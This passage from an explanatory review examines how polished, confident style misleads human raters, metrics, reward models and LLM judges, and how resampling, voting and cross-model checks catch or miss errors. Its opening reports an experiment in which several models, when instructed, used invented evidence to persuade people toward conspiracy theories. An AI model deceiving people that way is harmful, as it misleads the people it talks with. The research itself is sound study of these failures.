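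The fourth experiment also compared newer models, using a prompt that allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to argue for the theory in only 21 percent of conversations and usually argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points. The participants came from the same pool, which suggests that the difference was due to whether the model followed the instruction, not how sceptical its readers were.

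### Warnings, buttons and corrections

The simplest remedy is to warn people. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of genuine text and text with minor or major hallucinations. Those who had been warned about hallucinations rated both kinds of false text as less accurate, but their ratings of genuine text did not change significantly. A warning should have this selective effect, because one that lowered trust in everything would not help readers tell true from false.

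Liao and Sundar tested a much subtler warning, a small icon indicating that the information might be incorrect. The icon alone did not reduce trust. It may be easy to overlook, or people with a health question may be less alert to errors than people asked to rate accuracy. The two experiments differ in too many ways to determine the reason.

The experiment also tested two buttons that let users check whether evidence supported the answer. One group had to click before continuing, and another could choose whether to click. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and McVerry reports that nearly half of participants verified the information when they had the option. Those who clicked by choice may already have been suspicious, so the button may not explain all of their drop in trust. Because the answers were false, the experiment shows that checking can lower trust in misinformation, but not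 whether people who check a correct answer continue to trust it.

The people who most need an optional check may not use it. Yazan and colleagues let 199 participants search freely and used a browser extension to record which pages they visited. Ordinary websites were visited by 82 participants on all six questions and by 63 on none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere, and whether the chatbot was right made no significant difference to whether participants did so.

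Visiting more ordinary websites did not predict better accuracy either, though the researchers had picked questions on which websites disagree. Participants who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but this is only a correlation, and those participants may differ in other ways. Consulting other AI tools would also be a poor safeguard against an error that several models share.

Specific corrections had a larger effect. At the end of the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants whom the model had persuaded towards a conspiracy theory were told that it had misled them. A second conversation then rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. However, belief was measured immediately after the correction, and the method requires someone to identify the false claims first.

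### When the answer states its own uncertainty

A chatbot could also tell readers how sure it is. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, explanations began with some version of "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". This wording strongly affected readers' confidence, which dropped with each step down in stated certainty for all three models and both types of question.

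This helps only if the wording matches the chance that the answer is right. The researchers had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so a well-founded answer could come with "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of better-matched wording, they reanalyzed only the ratings where the phrase happened to fit the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation from existing ratings, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a chatbot that always worded its answers this way.

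Participants also judged the model better when its wording fitted its confidence, but their own multiple-choice answers, given after seeing the model's, were no more accurate. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find the right one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants went along with the model 82 percent of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33 percent of cases, while the model was right in 39 percent.

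## How style distorts human ratings and automated scores

Evaluators who compare models have to judge thousands of answers, so they usually rely on a score. Common scores are the number of words an answer shares with a reference text, the probability a language model assigns to it, the share of people who prefer it to another answer, and a grade from a model judge. Each can rank a wrong answer above a right one because of how they are worded.

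### Word overlap and probability

Overlap metrics such as BLEU and chrF, which come from machine translation, count the words or strings of characters that an answer shares with a reference. If the reference is "Adults can take one 200 mg tablet every eight hours", the wrong answer "Adults can take two 200 mg tablets every eight hours" shares eight of its ten words, while the correct answer "The limit is 200 mg three times a day" shares two. Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) note in *M-GATE* that these metrics penalise valid paraphrases and agree imperfectly with human judgement. They work better when the right answer has only one likely wording, such as when it is a name or a date.

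Other metrics use the probabilities of a language model and need no reference. The usual one is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. For a text of N tokens it is

exp(−(1/N) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i. Text that is easier to predict has a lower perplexity. Suppose a 20-token answer about dorvanol has "two" where it should have "one", and the model gave "one" 30 percent and "two" 20 percent. If no other probability changes, the error raises the perplexity by about 2 percent. A grammatical slip with a probability of 0.01 percent in the same place would raise it by about 49 percent. The score is far more sensitive to the bad grammar than to the overdose.

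### What human raters miss

People can look up a fact, but tone affects how many errors they find. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowd workers look for errors in 1,500 outputs from five models. Hidden instructions told the models to write cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and some outputs had no such instruction. The researchers then checked about 300 outputs themselves to estimate the true error rate. Leaving out refusals, the two groups reported factual errors in these shares of the outputs:

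| Tone | Crowd workers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in authoritative outputs about twice as often as in cautious ones. The workers reported less than a third as many, although they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers' rates are rough because they checked only about 60 outputs per tone, and they acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors the workers reported.

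Separate raters scored the outputs for overall quality, and more assertive outputs tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered the quality score much less than refusals did. General impressions also influenced how the workers judged the facts. They reported more factual errors in an answer when it appeared under a question it did not belong to, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the question.

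The models in this study are very old, but later research has found similar effects from other features of style. Steyvers and colleagues, for example, found that longer explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them spot errors. More recent evidence comes from websites where people vote on models' answers.

### Adjusting votes for style

On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a skill score. Style adjustment adds a term for the difference in style between the two answers:

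P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B + w × d)))

Here s_A and s_B are the skills of models A and B, d is how much more of a feature, such as length, A's answer has than B's, and w is the weight of that feature. A statistical fit estimates the skills and weights together from all the votes. It can separate the effect of skill from that of length because the same model writes long answers to some questions and short ones to others.

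If A and B are equally skilled and the style term w × d is 0.4, A gets 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60 percent, of the votes. A fit without the style term would count A's extra votes as skill and place A about 70 points above B on the Elo scale, which chess ratings use.

Arena first controlled for an answer's length and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages in Markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method and set out to explain why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Controlling for length and Markdown changed the ranking. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emojis and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard, which also adjusts for loading time.

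A change of one or two places in a model's ranking may not mean much. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, developed a method for testing how much a Bradley-Terry ranking depends on a few votes. Removing a very small share of the votes, chosen to affect the ranking most, can change which models come top.

Clear writing is part of a good answer, so one can reasonably object to removing the effect of style at all. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of automated peer review, accepts that clarity is a legitimate criterion. Someone choosing a chatbot for daily use may well want the unadjusted ranking. The adjustment can also go too far. If long answers win because they cover more, the style term gives length credit that belongs to content. Arena's *Sentiment Control* acknowledges a similar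 problem with tone, since answers with a positive tone may also be better.

Neither ranking measures correctness. If voters miss the errors in an authoritative answer, discounting its headers and bold text will not reveal them.

### Crossing style with content

A controlled experiment can separate style from content. The evaluator takes a correct answer, makes a copy with a deliberate error, and writes both in a polished and a plain style. The judge then scores each of the four versions without seeing the others. Say a judge gives the dorvanol answers these invented scores out of 10:

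| | Correct dose | Doubled dose |
|---|---|---|
| Polished | 9 | 8 |
| Plain | 6 | 4 |

The correct answers average 1.5 points more than the wrong ones (7.5 against 6), while the polished answers average 3.5 points more than the plain ones (8.5 against 5), so style affects the score more than content does. This judge would score a polished answer that recommends an overdose above a plain correct one. Polish also seems to hide errors, because doubling the dose lowers the score by 2 points in plain text but only 1 in polished text. A real test would average these differences over many questions.

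*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) pairs a plain correct answer about what happens to hair and nails after death with the false claim "It is an indisputable fact that hair and nails grow posthumously." A judge may prefer the false claim because of its confident tone, or because it rates the myth as true regardless of tone. To tell which, an evaluator would also need a confident correct answer and a plain wrong one. LLMBar, an earlier benchmark of 419 answer pairs, has the same limitation. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) describes these pairs as a clearly better answer set against one with superficially appealing distractors.

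The restyled copies should keep the same claims and, as far as possible, the same length. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) measured whether judges preferred an answer with a Markdown bullet in front of it and found that the result depended on the answer's length. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested 500 items for each type of bias and controlled for length when studying biases other than length.

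An evaluator should also check why the judge objects to an answer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), the faulty answers relied on a clause that was no longer in force. Gemma, an open model from Google, caught 76 percent of them when any complaint counted, but 24 percent when it had to name the clause and give the right reason. The judges also flagged a large share of matched correct answers, so the catch rate alone would have overstated their ability to detect errors. The 24 percent figure is uncertain because the program that checked the reasons agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

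*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design to test reward models. GPT-4o wrote correct and wrong answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The table shows how often three of the reward models scored the correct answer higher. Guessing would give 50 percent.

| Reward model | Correct answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
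|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork had the best average of the nearly 40 models tested, but style alone changed its accuracy by 42 points. When the wrong answer had the richer style, Skywork chose the right answer in only 28.4 percent of maths pairs and 30.7 percent of code pairs. SOLAR was more accurate when the wrong answer was longer or more formatted, so it seems to score short, plain text higher.

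A factual error may barely change a reward model's score. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66. These reward models are from 2024, though *Patterning in Practice* (2026) still uses the benchmark in its work on removing their biases.

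### What model judges reward

Model judges share some weaknesses with human raters. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that fake references and rich formatting sway both. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the effect of style with that of an error. They took one model's answers to a set of 500 questions, changed them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini compare them with GPT-4's answers. These changes lowered the model's score by the following amounts:

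| Change | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is slightly uneven because the sarcasm runs through the whole answer, while the error affects only one fact. But one fact can decide whether an answer is safe to use. For instance, the researchers might change a claim that a condition always holds to one that it never does.

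Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to rate answers on separate criteria. Across models, the overall ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the style ratings, 0.88 with correctness and 0.11 with conciseness. The correctness ratings came from the same judges, so they may reflect the judges' general impression of an answer more than its accuracy. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters ranked above GPT-4 on this benchmark, which the researchers attribute to its verbose and blandly polite answers.

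Newer judges also favour formatting. Soumik asked five models to compare pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The share of verdicts for Markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Part of this preference might be justified, because Markdown can make an answer easier to read, but two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while every model except GPT-4o chose it at least 73 percent of the time.

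Other biases were weaker or varied between models. The order of the answers had little effect. Gemini and Llama preferred padded answers to shorter ones, Claude slightly preferred the shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

In a more recent experiment that changed only the content of papers, Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 review 60 research papers and score them from 0 to 100. When five numbers in a paper's text contradicted the rest of the paper, the average score fell by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, that was less than the typical difference between two reviews of the same unchanged paper. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered scores by about 6 points with Opus and 2.5 with Sonnet, but did not lower them with Haiku.

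More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers. Nguyen and Bagci take this to mean that the reviewers saw the errors but barely lowered their scores. Some reviewers may have repeated a number in their summary without noticing the contradiction. In a pilot where the judge saw the clean and altered papers side by side, it usually preferred the clean one, because it could compare them and check the arithmetic. An evaluator with a single draft has no clean copy to give the judge. The experiment did not vary style, so it can't show how much scores would have risen with better writing.

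### Written rubrics and panels of judges

A common remedy is to give the judge a written rubric. Soumik combined five criteria with step-by-step reasoning and asked for a verdict on each pair in both orders. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5, to 71 percent, the highest of any setup. But human preferences are also biased by style, so a judge that agrees with them more does not necessarily catch more errors.

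Rubrics seem to work better when they cover specific content. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge with a checklist was wrong on 4.72 percent of the items, but the task was close to matching sentences, and the figure rises to 18.3 percent if verdicts the program couldn't read count as errors. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) examined a language-model system that scores written responses for specific competencies. Spelling mistakes had no noticeable effect on its scores until they reached 30 percent of characters, the sophistication of the writing had little effect, and off-topic responses lost many points. A judge's scores can therefore be largely unaffected by style when its task is narrow enough.

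Adding judges does not remove the mistakes they have in common. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took the 12 most confident errors that a specialised judging model made on each of seven datasets, and gave the same cases and criteria to three language models. On six of the seven datasets, 30 to 36 of their 36 verdicts repeated the error, compared with the 14 to 20 predicted by the study's baseline. The overlap is probably smaller for errors in general, because the study picked the most confident ones. In some of these cases, the judges may also have followed the rubric's wording when the human label did not.

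### Defects in text that reads well

A judge can only mark down a defect that it notices, and fluent models sometimes miss even grammatical errors. Burkert and colleagues tested 53 models on sentences written by linguists, 100 in each of 30 languages. Half of the sentences contained an error, and each model had to say whether there was a problem. In one example, from a set outside the scored test, the Finnish for "We were supposed to go to Thailand" used "Thaimaaseen" instead of the correct "Thaimaahan".

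They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, flagged 78 percent of the errors and passed 58 percent of the correct sentences. In a set of 50 errors and 50 correct sentences, that means 39 errors flagged (TP), 11 errors missed (FN), 29 correct sentences passed (TN) and 21 false alarms (FP), for a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0.37. Its reported score, an average over languages, is 0.36. Twenty-nine of the 53 models scored at or below chance, and together the models flagged only 45 percent of the errors.

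These results are weak evidence about everyday grammar, because the linguists kept only sentences that at least two of five models had misjudged, and the final test used the hardest of those. On errors that weren't selected this way, models that had scored near chance reached an MCC of 0.68 to 0.94. The tendency to accept wrong sentences is probably more general. In most languages, the linguists found it easier to write incorrect sentences that the models would accept than correct ones that the models would flag. Burkert and colleagues suggest that models learn to treat mistakes as normal if native speakers often make them in the training text.

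Models can also miss a contradiction between two well-formed sentences. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) used 25 pairs of nearly identical short stories. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. One version says earlier that she never worried about her diet, and the other says that she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. Six open models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt.

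Llama 3.1 70B best separated the coherent versions of the stories from the contradictory ones, with average scores of 6.47 and 4.61. Qwen2.5 7B gave them 6.63 and 6.61. Four of the six models separated them by less than a point, and when asked about quality instead of coherence, no model separated them by more than about 0.4. The two models that reason before answering did not solve the problem, and they sometimes reported contradictions in harmless details. The study did not test current commercial models, which are much stronger than all six.

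Perplexity did better than the ratings. The probability of the cheeseburger sentence, or its equivalent in the other stories, distinguished the versions in 69 to 88 percent of cases, compared with 52 to 77 percent for the coherence ratings. However, someone has to know in advance which sentence to test, and the method may detect surprise rather than contradiction. de Langis and colleagues tried a third version, in which a friend believes Mary is a vegetarian only because the friend has confused her with someone else. Mary's order is still unexpected, but the story now makes sense. Classifiers trained on the models' internal activations distinguished the contradictory stories from the ordinary coherent ones with 80 to 92 percent accuracy, but from these explained ones with only 41 to 64 percent.

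## Asking the same question many times

A judge who reads a single answer has little to go on besides its text, but asking the question again produces other answers to compare it with. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for one person, for example, at least two had to be wrong. The best-known procedures based on such comparisons are majority voting, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy.

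### Three ways to compare samples

Majority voting works for questions with a short final answer. An evaluator prompts the model to reason step by step, samples many solutions, extracts the final answer from each and keeps the most frequent one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem about the distance between a cyclist's two stops on a 60-mile ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. The most likely solution from PaLM, a Google model, left out the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer, 25, by different routes.

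Voting over 40 samples per question raised PaLM's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. The gain on a test of common sense was much smaller, from 79.0 to 80.7 percent. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the improvement.

A biography has no single final answer to count, so for longer texts Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, proposed scoring each sentence separately. The evaluator samples 20 more answers from the same prompt, then uses a language model to classify whether each one supports each sentence of the original. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average. If 14 of 20 new dorvanol answers support the two-tablet sentence and six do not, its score is 0.30. If all 20 repeat the wrong dose, its score is 0, the best possible, even though the sentence is false.

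A cheaper version uses an entailment classifier instead of a prompt. If the classifier gives a sample the score z_c for contradicting the sentence and z_e for entailing it, the sample contributes

exp(z_c) / (exp(z_e) + exp(z_c))

and the evaluator again averages over the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested both versions on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators had found errors in 73 percent of the sentences. The researchers measured how precisely each method flagged the sentences with errors, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Flagging at random would score 73. GPT-3's own token probabilities scored up to 87.5, the entailment version 92.5 and the prompt version 93.4. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings of whole passages only from 0.78 to 0.76.

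Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers to a question spread over different meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample ten answers and sort them into groups. Two answers belong together if, given the question, each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy is then

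H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of a group and the sum runs over all groups. The original version computes p from token probabilities. A simpler one, which works about as well, uses the share of samples in each group.

Suppose six of ten dorvanol answers recommend one tablet, three recommend two, and one recommends half a tablet. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 if all ten answers had different meanings and 0 if they were identical, even if all ten were wrong.

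Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.5 for guessing. The method sometimes made mistakes when grouping answers by meaning. In one case it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in different groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only arbitrary errors. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right protein variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next. They don't claim to detect misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data and repeats every time.

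### When a majority is likely to be right

The mathematical case for voting is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If n voters (an odd number) each have a probability p of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from n. Five voters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority 68 percent of the time. At 40 percent each, the majority is right only 32 percent of the time, and adding voters makes it worse. If the five are completely dependent, so that they always give the same answer, the majority is exactly as accurate as one of them.

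Wang and colleagues report a case where voting barely helped. When UL2, a much smaller model than PaLM, had to track whether a coin was heads up after several flips, it was right 50.4 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. A vote over 40 samples raised this to 50.5 percent.

Samples from one model are drawn independently from the same probabilities, which can favour a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions. On 80 percent of them, each sample has a 60 percent chance of being right, and on the other 20 percent it has a 10 percent chance. A single sample is right half the time. With enough samples, the majority answer is right on the first group of questions but wrong on the second, so accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent.

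Agreement would be a poor guide to this model's errors, though, because about 90 percent of the samples agree on the questions it gets wrong, compared with about 60 percent on those it gets right. An evaluator who trusted only answers with at least 80 percent agreement would accept only wrong answers. The example is extreme, but it shows that voting can raise accuracy even when a larger majority doesn't make an answer more likely to be correct.

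*Odds Law* (2026) states the general result that, as voters are added, the majority ends up wrong on exactly those questions where a factor the voters share pushes their chance of being right below one half. If that never happens, correlated errors only slow the majority's convergence on the correct answer.

### Agreement among witnesses

Philosophers studied this problem in the case of witnesses long before language models existed. In 1946 C. I. Lewis argued that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make the story probable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann (*Bayesian Epistemology*, 2003) and Erik Olsson (*Against Coherence*, 2005) later used probability theory to work out what such agreement can establish.

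Suppose each witness asserts a claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. If n witnesses assert it, and their reports are independent given the facts, then

odds after the reports = odds before × (p/q)ⁿ

If the odds start even, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, five independent matching reports raise them to 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88 percent. If four of the witnesses copied the first, the five reports count as one and the probability is 60 percent. If p equals q, no number of reports changes the odds. Agreement therefore adds evidence only when the witnesses are at least partly independent and each is somewhat reliable.

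The number of plausible wrong answers also affects q. Two people who guess a birthday at random have a 1 in 365 chance of choosing the same date, so a match is strong evidence that they were not guessing. They might both know the birthday, or both have read the same misprint. When one wrong answer is popular, q is high and agreement on that answer is much weaker evidence.

Bovens and Hartmann also considered reports of different statements that fit together, which is closer to what makes a text coherent. Let aᵢ be the probability, before any reports, that exactly i of the n statements are false, and let x = q/p, so that a low x means reliable reporters. After independent reports of all n statements, the probability that every one is true is

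a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Two invented sets of three statements each have a 20 percent chance of being entirely true. Set A has exactly two false statements the other 80 percent of the time. Set B has one false statement 20 percent of the time and three false ones 60 percent of the time. When reliable reporters (x = 0.1) assert all three statements, the probability that all three are true rises to 96 percent for set A and 91 percent for set B. With poor reporters (x = 0.5), the order reverses, with 50 percent for set A and 53 percent for set B. A measure of coherence depends only on how the statements fit together, not on who reports them, so it can't rank the two sets correctly in both cases. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that no such measure can guarantee that the more coherent set is the more probable one, even with everything else equal. Olsson proved a similar result for witnesses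 who report independently and have some initial credibility.

A single fluent answer usually fails to meet even those favourable conditions. In the dorvanol example, the total of 1,200 mg agrees with the two-tablet dose because the model derived the total from the dose, so their agreement is not independent evidence that either is correct.

### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models repeat the same mistake. For each question, they took the model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers, and called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 16 had the same meaning. Among Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. As models improve in this way, resampling therefore misses a growing share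 of their remaining mistakes.

Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on the two types of error separately, using four models and two datasets. Semantic entropy had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors, better than its original average, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow partly from the definition, since an error that never varies has almost no entropy, while some correct answers do vary. But detectors that don't rely on repeated sampling also did worse on self-consistent errors. These included the answer's probability, the model's own estimate of whether the answer was true, and classifiers trained on the model's internal activations.

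Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause, but they suggest common misconceptions in the training data. That would fit Krestnikov's finding that small models learn a consistently repeated false rule as readily as a true one. Resampling also leaves the wording of the question unchanged, so a mistake triggered by that wording will recur.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) uses 265,000 samples that 53 people on a university computer science course collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples for each question and setup. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test with four options per question, and AIME, a maths competition whose answers run from 0 to 999. The majority answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME. The higher correlations on AIME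 fit the witness argument, because two wrong answers seldom match by accident when there are a thousand possible answers, but the tests also differ in other ways.

GPT-4.1, the largest of the three models, was the most consistent on GPQA but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1-mini. In 77 percent of cases, at least 80 percent of its samples agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. For GPT-4.1-mini with step-by-step reasoning, the equivalent error rate was 28 percent. Ding shuffled the answer options and found that part of the agreement had come from the options' positions. These models are now old, and their error rates are no guide to those of current models. But a smaller check on newer Claude models, up to Opus 4.7, also found that the strongest model had high agreement on answers that were often wrong.

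### Errors that different models share

Asking a model trained by a different company may not expose an error, because different models often make the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

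More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Some of this may reflect mistakes in the answer key. A very accurate model makes few real errors, so questions with a wrong key would make up a larger share of its apparent errors, and other accurate models would be marked wrong for the same answers.

Using models from different companies reduces matching errors only slightly, if at all. On Helm, two models from the same company made matching errors only about 2 percentage points more often, after adjusting for accuracy. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found no advantage in combining models with different pretraining origins. Such pairs agreed on 43.9 percent of errors, compared with 42.0 percent for pairs with a shared origin.

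Overlapping errors limit what a vote among models can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the 90.5 percent of the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

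Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed the loss as a number of independent votes. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited panel would be worth only 2.6.

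The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas independent errors would imply 99.99 percent. Unanimity was still good evidence, but far weaker than it looked. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. However, the humans' disagreements were less correlated than the judges'.

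*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives how accurate an unlimited panel could be. It treats each model's errors as the result of one influence that affects every model and one that is its own, with ρ as the share of the variation due to the common influence. If each model has accuracy α, a majority vote among infinitely many of them is still wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

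where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that are 70 percent accurate and ρ = 0.5, this comes to about 23 percent, so the panel removes less than a quarter of the errors. At ρ = 1 it removes none.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction. But the paper cites correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

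Voting helps when the mistakes differ enough. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three methods of identifying members of the public in recordings of council meetings. Between 24 and 30 percent of each method's errors were unique to it, and the majority vote scored 87.7 percent, higher than any single method. An evaluator can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses measured correlations between agents' errors to choose how many approvals to require when wrongly accepting an answer is worse than wrongly rejecting it.

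### Detecting shared errors

Models share only some of their errors, and a detector can use the ones they don't share. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. This is compatible with the 60 percent on Helm, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options. The 9.6 percent includes questions that Llama answered correctly, and the answers were free text.

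Their detector gives the question and the first model's answer to a second model, without asking it to generate anything. A small classifier reads the second model's internal activations and estimates whether the answer is wrong. The final score is

(1 − λ) × s₁ + λ × s₂

where s₁ comes from a similar classifier on the first model, s₂ from the one on the second, and λ is the weight that works best on a set of validation questions. For self-consistent errors, this raised the AUC from between 0.75 and 0.86 to between 0.81 and 0.93. When the classifiers had learned from a different dataset, it rose from between 0.69 and 0.79 to between 0.79 and 0.88.

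Much of the improvement may come from the second model's greater knowledge. With Qwen2.5-72B checking the 7-billion-parameter version, the best λ was 1, which gives the first model no weight. Smaller second models also helped, but less. The method needs labelled examples. It also needs access to internal activations, which only the developers have for most commercial models.

In Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, two models judge the same fixed claims, and the danger is a false claim that both accept. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

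p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 10 percent of false claims and their errors are independent, they would both accept the same false claim 1 percent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, that figure rises to 3.7 percent.

The formula shows why choosing a more accurate second model can be better than choosing a more different one. Across 15 open models, the researchers used classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

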